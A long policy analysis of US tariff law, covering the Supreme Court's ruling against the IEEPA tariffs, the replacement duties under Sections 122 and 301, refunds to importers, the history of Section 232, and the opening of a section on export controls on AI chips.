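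Trump largely kept semiconductors out of the worldwide tariffs. His April 2 order exempted them, along with copper, lumber and medicines, and on April 11 he clarified that the exemption also covered smartphones, computers and the machines that make chips. The Commerce Department opened its Section 232 investigation of semiconductors that same month, so the administration was moving chips to a different law rather than deciding to leave them untaxed. Importers still had to pay the tariffs imposed under the drug emergency on computers made in China. But most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which that emergency did not cover.

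The tariffs aimed at the trade deficit acted on it directly, but a deficit that a president calls persistent is hard to describe as unusual. The drug tariffs worked indirectly, if at all. A tax on Canadian furniture does not intercept drugs, but it puts pressure on the Canadian government, which might then do more at the border. Like Nixon with his surcharge, the president was bargaining over the problem he had declared.

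The government also promoted benefits beyond either emergency. In its Supreme Court brief, it cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion and help produce international agreements worth up to $15 trillion. Some of those agreements may have narrowed trade deficits, a declared aim, but the revenue was a separate benefit and became central to the case.

### Why "regulate" does not include "tax"

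Five small importers and 12 states sued over the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, a specialized federal court, and two other small importers sued in a district court in Washington, D.C. Both courts ruled against the tariffs. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in trade cases, agreed with the trade court but held only that IEEPA did not authorize these particular tariffs, which were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Only four of its judges said that the law allowed no tariffs at all.

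The Supreme Court took that broader position. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that decided the case. The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose taxes and duties, and a tariff is a tax that importers pay to the Treasury. The government conceded that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime. Its case therefore depended entirely on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in IEEPA.

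The passage containing those words uses nine verbs for what a president may do to a transaction, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit". It doesn't mention tariffs or duties, although Congress has consistently named them when granting a tariff power. Roberts accepted that "regulate" is a broad word, but the government could not find any federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The government agreed, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it.

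Roberts drew two more arguments from the same passage. The verb "regulate" applies to exports as well as imports, so if it included taxing, Congress would have authorized export taxes, which the Constitution forbids. The other eight verbs let the president sanction foreigners or control Americans who deal with them, but none lets him raise revenue.

The government argued that a president who may ban imports outright must be allowed the milder step of taxing them. Roberts wrote that a tariff differs "in kind, not degree" from the other powers because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury. The government also relied on *Yoshida*, the 1975 decision upholding Nixon's surcharge. Roberts thought that one limited opinion from a specialized court had not settled the meaning of "regulate" before Congress reused the word in 1977.

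### Where the six justices parted

Two further parts of Roberts's opinion are not binding because only Gorsuch and Barrett joined them. In them he applied the "major questions doctrine", under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of great economic and political importance. The Court had relied on the doctrine in 2023 to reject President Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. Roberts found the stakes of the tariffs far larger and noted that Congress usually attaches caps, time limits or required investigations to the tariff powers it delegates.

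Roberts refused the government's request for an exception for emergency laws, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because only Congress has the power to impose them in peacetime.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and saw no need for the doctrine. Jackson added that the House and Senate reports from the 1970s showed that Congress had meant to grant the power to freeze and control foreign property.

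The split matters for future technology disputes. If a cloud company argued that Congress had never clearly authorized a sweeping IEEPA rule, it would need at least two votes from Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson. Three justices have now applied the major questions doctrine to an emergency law, but the three dissenters would keep it out of foreign affairs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have resisted the doctrine in earlier cases, although an ordinary argument about the text might still win them over.

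### The case for the tariffs

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, wrote the main dissent. He argued that tariffs are as common a tool for controlling imports as quotas and embargoes, and that dictionaries of the period defined "regulate" as to control or to adjust by rule. He also pointed out that Congress wrote IEEPA shortly after a court had upheld Nixon's surcharge under the same words, and one year after the Supreme Court had upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil under Section 232. In his view, Congress would have changed the wording if it had wanted to exclude tariffs.

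Kavanaugh thought the majority's rule was odd because a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on them. It is odd, and a president who wants to press a foreign government through IEEPA must now choose a harsher measure or none. But there is a practical reason to treat embargoes and tariffs differently. An embargo hurts American buyers and earns the government nothing, while a tariff brings in money that officials may be reluctant to give up once the threat has passed.

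He also rejected the claim that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could have stopped the tariffs. Either chamber could refuse to fund their collection, or hold up nominations and other bills until the president gave way. Congress does have these powers, but its members would have to risk a wider budget fight to use them, and they had not done so in the year the tariffs had lasted.

### What the ruling left alone

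The Court wrote that it was not defining the full extent of the power to regulate imports. It treated bans and restrictions on transactions as normal uses of IEEPA, citing a past president's ban on diamonds from rebel forces in Sierra Leone. The ruling left embargoes, asset freezes and licensing rules in place.

The IEEPA orders most relevant to AI hardware, issued from 2019 to 2023, cover supply chains, cloud computing and investment. They raise no revenue, so the reasoning in *Learning Resources* does not apply to them. A president could also still use IEEPA to ban imports of a foreign company's chips or freeze its American assets. Charging a fee for an IEEPA license would be riskier, because the Court found no power to raise revenue anywhere in the act, and an importer could challenge the fee on that ground.

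The justices did not decide whether either emergency was real. Roberts noted that Trump had "deemed" the threats unusual and extraordinary, then turned to what tools the law provides. In May 2025, the Court of International Trade had held that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" the drug threat, as IEEPA requires, because taxing lawful goods only created leverage over other governments. The Supreme Court struck down the same tariffs without ruling on that point. Its decision therefore did not strengthen the rule against using emergency powers for another purpose, which is IEEPA's main protection against a change of goal.

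One IEEPA measure affecting customs duties also continued. American law generally lets people import up to $800 of goods a day duty-free. Trump had used IEEPA to suspend that exemption, and he renewed the suspension on the day of the ruling. Axle of Dearborn, an auto-parts business, had already challenged the suspension in the Court of International Trade, which had put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided the tariff dispute.

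### The replacements

A *substitution* occurs when officials re-impose a blocked or expired measure under a different law. Trump began one on the day of the ruling by announcing a 10% surcharge on imports under a law that no president had used before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). The table shows the sequence.

| Law | Rate | Reach | Stated reason | Dates |
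|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | At least 10% under the worldwide tariffs; up to 145% on Chinese goods | Almost all trading partners | Drug trafficking; trade deficits | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Section 122 | 10% | Worldwide | International payments problems | February 24 to July 24, 2026 |
| Section 301 | 10% or 12.5% | 60 economies | Failure to ban goods made with forced labor | Announced July 23, 2026 |
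| Section 301 | 10% to 35% | 14 economies | Excess manufacturing capacity | Proposed November 25, 2026 |

Under the U.S. Code's *Balance-of-payments authority*, the first replacement, a Section 122 surcharge, may not exceed 15% or last more than 150 days unless Congress extends it. The president must also be responding to "fundamental international payments problems", such as a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit. Trump stated that the country had such problems in his proclamation, the Federal Register's *Imposing a Temporary Import Surcharge To Address Fundamental International Payments Problems* (2026). His evidence included the trade deficits he had used to justify the IEEPA tariffs.

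A few months earlier, the government itself had told the Federal Circuit in a brief that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to the 2025 emergency, because trade deficits are "conceptually distinct from balance-of-payments deficits". The libertarian Cato Institute's *Section 122* calls the surcharge illegal, arguing that Congress wrote the law in 1974 for a world of fixed exchange rates and that the problem it addressed disappeared once currencies floated. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, finding it unclear whether the law covers trade deficits and how far courts would defer to the president.

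The 150 days gave the administration time to prepare longer-lasting tariffs. Section 301 of the same 1974 act allows tariffs against foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce, but only after an investigation. On March 12, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) opened 60 investigations at the president's direction, each into an economy's failure to ban imports made with forced labor. It held hearings in April, announced its findings on June 2, took comments and held more hearings in July. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer imposed the new duties on July 23, when the surcharge was due to expire just after midnight that night (USTR, 2026).

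The 60 economies supply 99.4% of US imports, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*, although the agency exempted some products. The 10% rate generally applied to economies that had banned imports made with forced labor, fully or in part, or had committed to do so in a trade agreement. Most others got 12.5%, and separate terms applied to the European Union, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland.

The government has a serious argument for these duties. The United States has barred goods made with forced labor for nearly a century, and Greer argued that decades of moral persuasion had not removed them from world trade. By July, 10 trading partners had agreed to adopt such bans in trade agreements, and others had enacted them during the investigations. But the duties fit this aim poorly. A country that did what Washington asked still paid 10%, only 2.5 percentage points less than one that did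 nothing, and the duty applied to most of a country's goods, whether or not they were made with forced labor.

On November 25, Greer issued findings against 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity, meaning factories that produce far more than their markets can absorb. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists draft ceilings of 35% for Vietnam, 25% for India, 20% for China and Singapore, and 15% for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union. USTR took the forced-labor duties into account when it set these figures, so the two sets of duties would not simply be added together. None of the capacity tariffs is in effect, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027.

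Excess capacity is closer than forced labor to Trump's original complaint about trade and manufacturing. Greer defended the proposed tariffs by saying that leaders including Trump, Biden and Xi Jinping had recognized the problem since 2016, but that statements at international meetings had changed little, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Christopher Gundermann of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the tariffs would hurt efforts to solve the problem.

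The November design would lower Vietnam's ceiling to 20%, India's to 17% and Singapore's to 10% if each country concluded a trade agreement with the United States. China's 20% matches the rate in an arrangement the two governments reached in October 2025, when the IEEPA tariffs were still in force.

### Refunding $166 billion

The Supreme Court did not address refunds, though Kavanaugh predicted that the process would be a "mess". In March 2026, Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade ordered customs officials to create a refund system for every importer that had paid the tariffs. The system opened on April 20, and the agency had accepted claims worth $89.6 billion by June 1 (Anderson, *As US Customs refines its tariff refund system*, 2026). Refunds paid passed $100 billion in early August (ABC News, *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds*,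 2026).

By the end of that month the government had paid more than $115 billion, over two-thirds of the total. Thousands of importers were still waiting, many of them small businesses or people who had bought taxed goods online. Some had run into technical errors or filed the wrong paperwork, and others had imported through a larger company that was the official importer.

The government argues that only companies that sued are legally entitled to refunds, and it has appealed Eaton's order. That would exclude most of the more than 330,000 importers who paid the tariffs, since they had filed only about 2,500 lawsuits by June. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an attempt to get around this problem through a class action, which the trade court certified on October 8. In November, the importers' lawyers asked the court to order automatic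 refunds with interest for the whole class. The government has until December 9 to respond.

Refunds go to importers, some of whom had already raised prices to cover the tariffs. Consumers who paid those higher prices can't claim refunds themselves in this process and depend on companies to share the money.

### A restored limit, or a new legal basis?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* describes the ruling as an important correction. It argues that courts had long let presidents fill gaps in trade laws because they saw foreign affairs as the president's domain, and that the Court refused to do so here. The practical effects support this view. Trump can no longer use IEEPA to triple a country's tariff within a week, or to threaten a new one as he did with Mexico. The first replacement tariff had a cap and an expiry date,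 and the next took more than four months of hearings and comments. The refunds matter most, because a replacement tariff can raise new money without making the earlier collection lawful.

Kavanaugh, who thought IEEPA did authorize the tariffs, had suggested that the ruling might not constrain presidents much. He wrote that, in effect, the majority held that Trump had "checked the wrong statutory box", and that other laws might justify most or all of the tariffs, perhaps with a few more procedural steps. Much of what followed supports his view. The 10% minimum tariff of April 2025 returned as a 10% surcharge and then as a 10% forced-labor duty, with a new official reason each time. The Star's *US proposes tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 economies* (2026) described the June findings as part of an effort to rebuild the emergency tariffs. USTR received more than 1,600 comments on the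 proposal, and the final duties kept both proposed rates.

The Court took away the president's power to set tariffs overnight at any rate, which was a substantial loss, but it did little to tie tariffs to their stated purposes. When a rate stays the same while its justification moves from trade deficits to payments problems to forced labor, it suggests that officials chose the tariff first and the reason afterward. The administration can answer that its underlying aim, to reduce trade imbalances and rebuild manufacturing, has been constant and public, and that Congress passed several tariff laws for presidents to choose from. That is a fair defense of the policy, but it implies that the stated legal grounds are not the main reason for the tariffs.

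The ruling affected AI chips least. Trump had imposed his chip tariff under Section 232 five weeks earlier, so it needed no replacement, and USTR excluded goods subject to Section 232 tariffs from the July duties. Roberts had distinguished Section 232 from IEEPA partly because Section 232 lets a president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports.

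## How has Section 232 been used since 1962?

For more than fifty years, presidents rarely used Section 232, and when they did, they nearly always targeted oil. Between 1962 and 2016, officials completed 25 investigations and found a threat to national security in nine. Between 2017 and the end of October 2026, they completed 19 and found a threat in 18. Congress did not change the test for a threat in that time.

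The table combines the case list that Fefer, Hammond and colleagues compiled for Congress in *Section 232 Investigations* (2020) with later cases from the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026). It also includes two cases that closed in October 2026.

| Period | Investigations completed | Threat found | Import limits or tariffs in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
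| 1962–2016, oil | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 1962–2016, all other goods | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017–2020 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 2021–2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 to October 2026 | 11 | 11 | 7 |

### A restraint that became a power

Section 232 grew out of a provision in the Trade Agreements Extension Act of 1954 that barred the president from cutting a tariff if the cut might threaten domestic production needed for national defense. In 1955 Congress added a power to raise barriers against imports that threatened security. Worries about petroleum, lead, zinc and fluorspar, a mineral used in steelmaking, seem to have prompted the change, but the Senate committee preferred a general rule to a list of commodities.

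In 1958 Congress told officials to look beyond military supply and consider how foreign competition affected the "economic welfare of individual domestic industries". It also gave companies the right to ask for an investigation. Congress carried these provisions, including the economic language that officials now rely on, into Section 232 in 1962. Dwight Eisenhower used the earlier law to put quotas on imported oil in 1959, and they lasted until 1973.

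### Oil, and a long list of refusals

Before 2017, officials turned down almost every request for protection outside the oil industry. Makers of watches, ball bearings, gears, circuit breakers and plastic-molding machines failed to get a finding that imports threatened national security. In 1992 two American companies complained about imports of the ceramic packages that hold computer chips, and the Commerce Department found no threat from those either.

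Requests from inside the government also failed. It started ten of the 26 cases opened before 2017, and four of those ended without a finding. One came from the secretary of defense, who asked in 1982 about imported nuts, bolts and large screws. (The 26th case closed early because the bearing makers who had brought it withdrew.)

The only finding that did not concern oil was on machine tools, which cut and shape metal. Ronald Reagan put off a formal decision and instead persuaded Japan and Taiwan to limit their exports from 1986, while a domestic program aimed to revive the American industry. The limits ran until the end of 1993. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have since agreed to ban such arrangements.

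Presidents restricted oil imports five times. Richard Nixon replaced Eisenhower's quotas with license fees, and Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter added fees of their own. Carter also banned Iranian oil in November 1979, eight days after the embassy seizure, and Reagan banned Libyan oil in 1982. Both bans had as much to do with foreign policy as with supply, and each president replaced his ban with broader sanctions before leaving office.

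In the last three oil cases, opened in 1987, 1994 and 1999, the Commerce Department found that imports threatened national security but advised against restricting them. In the 1987 case it concluded that quotas, fees or tariffs would not be "cost beneficial" and would weaken national security in the long run. In the other two it thought that existing energy programs would work better. Each president followed the advice. The record up to 2016 is therefore evidence against the idea that a security power always grows, because officials sometimes declined to find a threat and sometimes found one but chose not to act.

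### Algonquin: a fee can "adjust" imports

Ford's fees led to the Supreme Court decision that every later Section 232 tariff rests on. In January 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, he announced an extra fee on imported crude oil that would start at $1 a barrel and rise to $3. Several northeastern states, a group of utilities and a congressman sued. They argued that the power to "adjust the imports" of a product only let the president limit its quantity, and that Ford was using it to raise money. A federal appeals court agreed.

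In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the word "adjust" did not limit the president to quotas, and that members of Congress had discussed duties and fees when they debated the law in 1955. A fee affects imports as directly as a quota does, but through price instead of quantity. Marshall also rejected the claim that Congress had delegated its power without guidance, because the president could act only after a finding of a threat and only as far as necessary to remove it.

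Marshall called the holding "a limited one" and warned that it did not cover every measure with some remote effect on imports. That warning became relevant in April 1980, when Carter announced a new fee on imported crude oil, designed to add about ten cents a gallon to the price of gasoline, whether it was refined from American or foreign oil. A federal district court blocked the program in May because it mainly discouraged gasoline use, whatever the source, and its effect on imports was too indirect.

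Fefer and colleagues recount that a House committee voted 27 to 7 to disapprove the fee, and that Congress, without waiting for the appeal, ended the program on June 6 through an amendment to a federal debt-limit bill. Carter vetoed the bill, and both chambers overrode him by large margins. This is the only time Congress has undone a Section 232 measure, and it did so in response to a tax that every driver would have noticed. The court's decision is the nearest precedent for anyone who argues that the 2026 tariff on AI chips does not adjust imports.

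### Steel and aluminum in 2018

Donald Trump's first administration opened investigations of steel and aluminum in April 2017. It defined national security to include the "general security and welfare of certain industries" beyond those that supply the military. The definition covered 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including transport, food and the power grid. The Commerce Department had taken it from its 2001 investigation of iron ore and semi-finished steel, which found no threat. Investigators before 2001 had generally focused more narrowly on defense needs or excessive reliance on foreign suppliers.

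In January 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross reported that steel and aluminum imports threatened national security. He argued that steel mills have high fixed costs and need to run at about 80% of capacity to survive in the long term. Cheap imports, which Ross traced to a worldwide glut driven by China, were keeping American mills below that level. If enough of them closed, the country could not expand production in a crisis. He offered the president a choice of tariffs or quotas, on all countries or on selected ones.

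Defense Secretary James Mattis agreed that imports based on unfair trade practices harmed national security. But he wrote that the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal and that the department expected no trouble getting it. He worried about the effect on allies and recommended targeted tariffs to push other countries to help stop Chinese producers from sending their metal through third countries.

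On March 8, 2018, Trump chose the broad version and ordered a 25% tariff on steel and a 10% tariff on aluminum from nearly every country, on top of existing duties, starting on March 23. In 2019, the European Union supplied 21% of American steel imports by value, while China, the source of the glut, supplied about 3%, partly because earlier duties had already kept out much of its steel. Canada was among the top suppliers of both metals, and US law treats it as part of the American defense industrial base.

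#### Exemptions for sale

Trump invited countries with a "security relationship" with the United States to propose other ways to address the threat. The results varied widely.

- South Korea and Brazil accepted quotas on steel, and Argentina accepted quotas on both metals.
- Australia got a full exemption without any quota.
- Canada and Mexico got a temporary exemption while they renegotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the administration tied its continuation to the outcome.
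- The European Union got a reprieve until June 1 and then paid the tariffs, as did Canada and Mexico.

The quotas fit the finding because they limited the imports Ross had blamed, and Congress had expressly allowed such agreements. The treatment of Canada and Mexico is harder to defend, because a trade agreement covering cars, dairy products and digital commerce does little for US steel production. Trump lifted the tariffs on both countries in May 2019, partly to win votes in Congress for the new agreement. The administration got a system for monitoring metal shipments in return, so the goal changed only in part.

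In August 2018 Trump doubled the steel tariff on Turkey to 50% during a dispute over a jailed American pastor, and wrote on Twitter that relations with Turkey were "not good at this time". The official proclamation instead cited American mills' low output and described Turkey as a major steel exporter. Trump returned the rate to 25% in May 2019. The doubling is the clearest sign that the goal of the 2018 program changed, although the written justification matched the original finding.

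Companies could also apply for exclusions if American producers could not supply what they needed. By March 2020 the Commerce Department had received 179,128 requests, granted 78,569 and denied 25,440.

#### From metal to nails

The tariffs raised the price of steel in the United States, which hurt American manufacturers that used it. A foreign nail maker could buy cheaper steel and ship finished nails without paying the duty. In January 2020 Trump extended the tariffs to "derivative" products, including nails, wire and vehicle bumpers. He said that mills were still running below the target and that imports of finished goods were undermining the original duties.

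He did not order a new investigation, although the 2018 reports had not covered these products. Representative Jackie Walorski, a Republican, asked the Commerce Department why none was needed and how the change would raise mills' output. The extension is scope growth, since it served the same aim of keeping mills busy. Such growth tends to continue because each new duty raises costs for manufacturers that buy the taxed product, which gives them a reason to ask for protection too.

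### Why the lawsuits failed

Importers challenged the metal tariffs in three main ways, and lost each time.

The American Institute for International Steel, a trade association, argued that Section 232 was unconstitutional because it gave the president lawmaking power with no real limits. In *American Institute for International Steel v. United States*, the Court of International Trade rejected the challenge in 2019, ruling that *Algonquin* had already settled the question. Judge Gary Katzmann wrote separately that he had serious doubts about the law but was bound by the precedent. The Federal Circuit affirmed in 2020.

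Transpacific Steel, an importer of Turkish steel, argued that Trump had doubled the tariff to 50% months after the legal deadline for carrying out a response. The trade court agreed and also found it unfair to single out importers of Turkish steel. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), a divided Federal Circuit panel reversed on both points. The majority read the deadline as applying only to the start of a plan of action, which the president could then adjust to reach the same goal. It reasoned that security threats can change and that Congress would not have wanted to lock the president into his first response.

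PrimeSource Building Products, a company that imports nails, challenged the derivative tariffs over the same deadline and also won in the trade court. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *PrimeSource Building Products v. United States* (2023). It held that the president could extend a tariff to derivatives to stop importers from getting around it, even though the investigation had dealt only with the metal. The Supreme Court declined to hear any of the three cases.

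In a fourth case, *USP Holdings v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected the argument that a threat must be imminent and refused to examine whether the commerce secretary's reasoning was arbitrary. Courts will therefore review whether officials followed the statute's procedures and stayed within its text, but not whether the threat is real.

These rulings make sense for a security law, because judges have little expertise in security and circumstances change. They also allow a finding to be used for much longer than Congress's deadlines imply. When Trump imposed tariffs on cars in March 2025, he relied on an investigation that the Commerce Department finished in February 2019. His first administration had kept that report from the public even after Congress passed a law in December 2019 ordering its release within 30 days. Joe Biden's administration published it in 2021.

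### The WTO rulings

Foreign governments could instead challenge the tariffs under WTO agreements, in which the United States has promised not to raise its tariffs above agreed ceilings. A member may still take measures it considers necessary to protect its "essential security interests" in a few situations, including in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

The United States argued that each country decides for itself whether the national-security exception applies, so a WTO panel could not review that decision. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey pursued their complaints to the end, while other trading partners settled theirs. In December 2022 the panels ruled for all four, finding that the tariffs broke American commitments and that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminum was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

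Under Biden, the trade representative's office rejected the reasoning and said it would not remove the duties. In January 2023 the government appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members. The decisions had no legal force because a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. The Biden administration's refusal to remove the duties suggests that both parties had adopted a broad view of security tariffs by then.

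Biden kept the metal tariffs but replaced those on the European Union, Japan and Britain with arrangements that let in a fixed amount of metal duty-free. In 2023 he also used the aluminum tariff, which began as a way to keep American smelters open, as a sanction. He raised the duty on Russian aluminum to 200% in response to the war in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026).

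### The wave of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Trump canceled every country exemption from the steel and aluminum tariffs, arguing that exemptions undermined the tariffs' purpose. He raised the aluminum rate to 25% and then, in June, raised both rates to 50%. The Commerce Department set up a process for American companies to request tariffs on more products, and in August 2025 it added more than 400 product codes at once.

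Some of this growth has since reversed. In April 2026 Trump ended the request process and dropped duties on hundreds of products that contained little metal. But he also began taxing the full value of the remaining goods, whereas importers had previously paid mostly on just the metal inside them. By August the department was asking for comments on 14 proposed additions, including brass instruments, floor safes and fire extinguishers (Seol, 2026).

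Since January 2025 the department has also opened 13 investigations. The table shows the main results, except those for chips and polysilicon, the refined silicon used in chips and solar panels. Most of the dates and rates, which run through July 2026, come from *Section 232 Explained*, a column by the trade specialist William Reinsch for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

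| Goods | Date | Duty | Stated security reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and car parts | March 2025 | 25%; 15% for most imports from Japan, South Korea and the EU | Foreign competition deprives American-owned carmakers of money for research that also serves the military |
| Steel and aluminum | June 2025 | 50% on most metal; lower on many finished goods | Mills and smelters need high output to stay open and supply defense and infrastructure |
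| Copper | August 1, 2025 | 50% on semi-finished products | Ships, aircraft and ammunition need copper, and US smelting capacity is weak |
| Timber, lumber and furniture | October 14, 2025 | 10% on softwood lumber; 25% on cabinets, vanities and upholstered furniture | The military uses wood in buildings, munitions transport and some missile-defense parts |
| Heavy trucks and buses | November 1, 2025 | 25% on trucks and parts; 10% on buses | Military supply, emergency services and freight depend on trucks |
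| Critical minerals | January 2026 | None; talks | Weapons and industry rely on minerals processed abroad |
| Patented medicines | July 31 and September 29, 2026 | 100%; lower for some countries and companies | The quantity and circumstances of imported medicines and ingredients |
| Drones | September 2026 | 100% on large or sensitive types; 25% on smaller ones; 10% or 15% for some countries | Some drones have capabilities that are sensitive for national security |
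| Wind turbines | October 22, 2026 | None; talks | Remote access through imported inverters, and interference with radar |
| Robotics and industrial machinery | October 28, 2026 | None; 180 days for talks | Factories need the machines to build weapons, and foreign parts carry cybersecurity risks |

In July 2026, the investigation of aircraft and jet engines also ended in talks. By the end of October, only the investigations of medical supplies and anthracite coal were still open.

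The reasons vary widely in strength. The case for drones is close to the ordinary meaning of security. Xinhua's *U.S. to impose tariffs on drone imports* (2026) lists a takeoff weight above 25 kilograms and thermal imaging among the features that trigger the 100% rate, so the highest duty falls on the drones most useful in war. The case for wind turbines is similar. Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026) describes a concern that someone abroad could tamper with electrical equipment. But a tariff would be an odd remedy for a remote-access flaw, and Trump did not impose one.

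The security case for furniture is much weaker. The finding on wood products mentioned real military uses, but bathroom vanities are not used to make missile parts. Reinsch wrote that kitchen cabinets "don't pass the laugh test" and called trucks and coal debatable, but he thought officials could probably establish a security link for most of the other goods.

The copper tariff may be sensible policy, but its exemptions fit the national-security finding poorly. Weak domestic smelting and refining was a large part of the stated threat, yet Trump exempted refined copper, which makes up roughly half of all copper imports. The exemption protects American factories that buy refined copper from higher costs, and the 50% duty protects them from foreign competitors. The tariff does much less for smelters.

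#### Deals over cars and drugs

Most car imports from the largest overseas suppliers no longer face the full 25% tariff. Japan, South Korea and the European Union negotiated a 15% rate, and Britain negotiated a 10% rate on 100,000 vehicles a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These rates were part of broader trade agreements that also covered issues such as foreign investment and access for American exports.

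A car from Japan, which has a trade agreement with the United States, does not seem to threaten national security less than a car from a country without one. A defender would answer that the agreements brought promises to invest in American industry, which the tariff is meant to rebuild. That argument holds for a car plant in Tennessee but not for a lower foreign tariff on American beef.

The drug tariffs are better designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance and Procedures for Implementing Tariff Adjustments for Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2026) sets a lower rate for companies that sign agreements with the Commerce Department to move production to the United States. This works like a duty on optical glass that foreign companies can avoid by building a glassworks in the country. The zero rate for certain drugs is more mixed. A treatment for a rare disease can qualify by meeting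 an urgent health need, but also because its country of origin has a trade agreement or is about to get one.

#### Faster findings

The process has become quicker. The steel case took 338 days from the start of the investigation to the first tariff and included a public hearing. The copper case took 144 days and had no hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 National Security Tariffs on Copper Imports*. The 270-day limit is a maximum and hearings are optional, so an administration can move quickly.

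A fast investigation is easier to defend when the matter is urgent. Other investigations have run well past the legal deadline. The reports on drones, polysilicon, wind turbines, robots and medical supplies were all overdue in July 2026, and Congress set no penalty for lateness.

### Does the finding still limit anything?

The government argues that industrial capacity is itself a defense asset. The military needs only 3% of steel output today, but a long war would require far more, and a mill that closed ten years earlier could not supply it. The same reasoning applies to machines that make other machines. In the robotics proclamation, Trump wrote that the country needs them to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions and that American companies do not make enough of these machines (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

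Supporters can also point out that Congress has told officials to weigh economic welfare since the 1950s and has declined to define national security. The White House's slogan that "economic security is national security", recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2025), goes further than the law, but Congress did not rule out moving in that direction. A flexible definition also lets the government respond to threats that nobody foresaw in 1962, such as cheap drones.

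Critics reply that if an industry counts as vital to national security because it matters to the economy, almost any large industry qualifies, and the test no longer distinguishes a steel mill from a cabinet maker. Case outcomes support them, because officials found a threat in one of 17 completed cases outside oil before 2017, and in 18 of 19 since.

Part of that jump is innocent, because an administration that chooses its own cases will choose those where it expects to find a threat, while companies petition whether or not they have a good argument. But earlier administrations also chose some of their own cases, and several of those still found no threat. The definition adopted in 2001 doesn't explain the jump either, because its first use ended in a refusal. The most likely cause is that officials now decide on a tariff policy first and then look for a law to support it, which is consistent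 with how the government replaced its IEEPA tariffs.

The required finding still limits presidents. The government must proceed one industry at a time and wait months for each, so a president cannot use Section 232 to tax all imports overnight. Presidents have also continued to decline to act on some findings. In 2019 Trump disagreed with the Commerce Department's finding on uranium and set up a working group instead. He accepted its finding on titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal used in aircraft, but did not restrict imports. Biden accepted a finding on permanent magnets and turned to domestic supply programs. Trump has held back on minerals, aircraft, wind turbines and robots since January 2026.

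Reinsch takes these recent cases as a sign that the administration has learned that tariffs can hurt the industries they are meant to protect. American factories need foreign robots, and airlines and engine makers need foreign parts. The Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about oil in the 1980s. The cost to American buyers has therefore been the most effective limit on Section 232. This limit is weakest where buyers are scattered or have little influence in Washington, as people shopping for bathroom vanities usually are.

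Members of Congress have proposed stronger limits several times. One 2019 bill would have limited the definition of national security to protection against foreign aggression, required Congress to approve any tariff and moved the investigation from the Commerce Department to the Defense Department. Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican who chaired the committee responsible for trade, sought a compromise but said in 2020 that it had stalled, partly because some Republicans did not want to seem to oppose Trump. Moving the investigation would probably matter most, because the Defense Department had only an advisory role in 2018, when it told the president that it needed little steel or aluminum and favored narrower tariffs.

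## Have export controls on AI chips kept to their first aim?

BIS can restrict chip exports without a finding that they pose a threat, which a president needs from the Commerce Department before taxing imports under Section 232. The best standard for judging its rules is therefore the reasons it published in October 2022, when it first imposed broad controls on AI chips. BIS wanted to keep American computing power out of China's military, weapons programs and surveillance systems. Most later rules pursued that aim in more countries and against more ways of getting computing power. But officials have also suspended one rule as part of a trade truce with China, and have gradually broadened the threat they describe.

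| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for China | In force, with revisions |
| October 2023 | New thresholds, more countries and a parent-company test | In force, with revisions |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing framework | Never enforced; most of it formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on affiliates of listed companies | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
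| May 2026 | Notice on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | In force |
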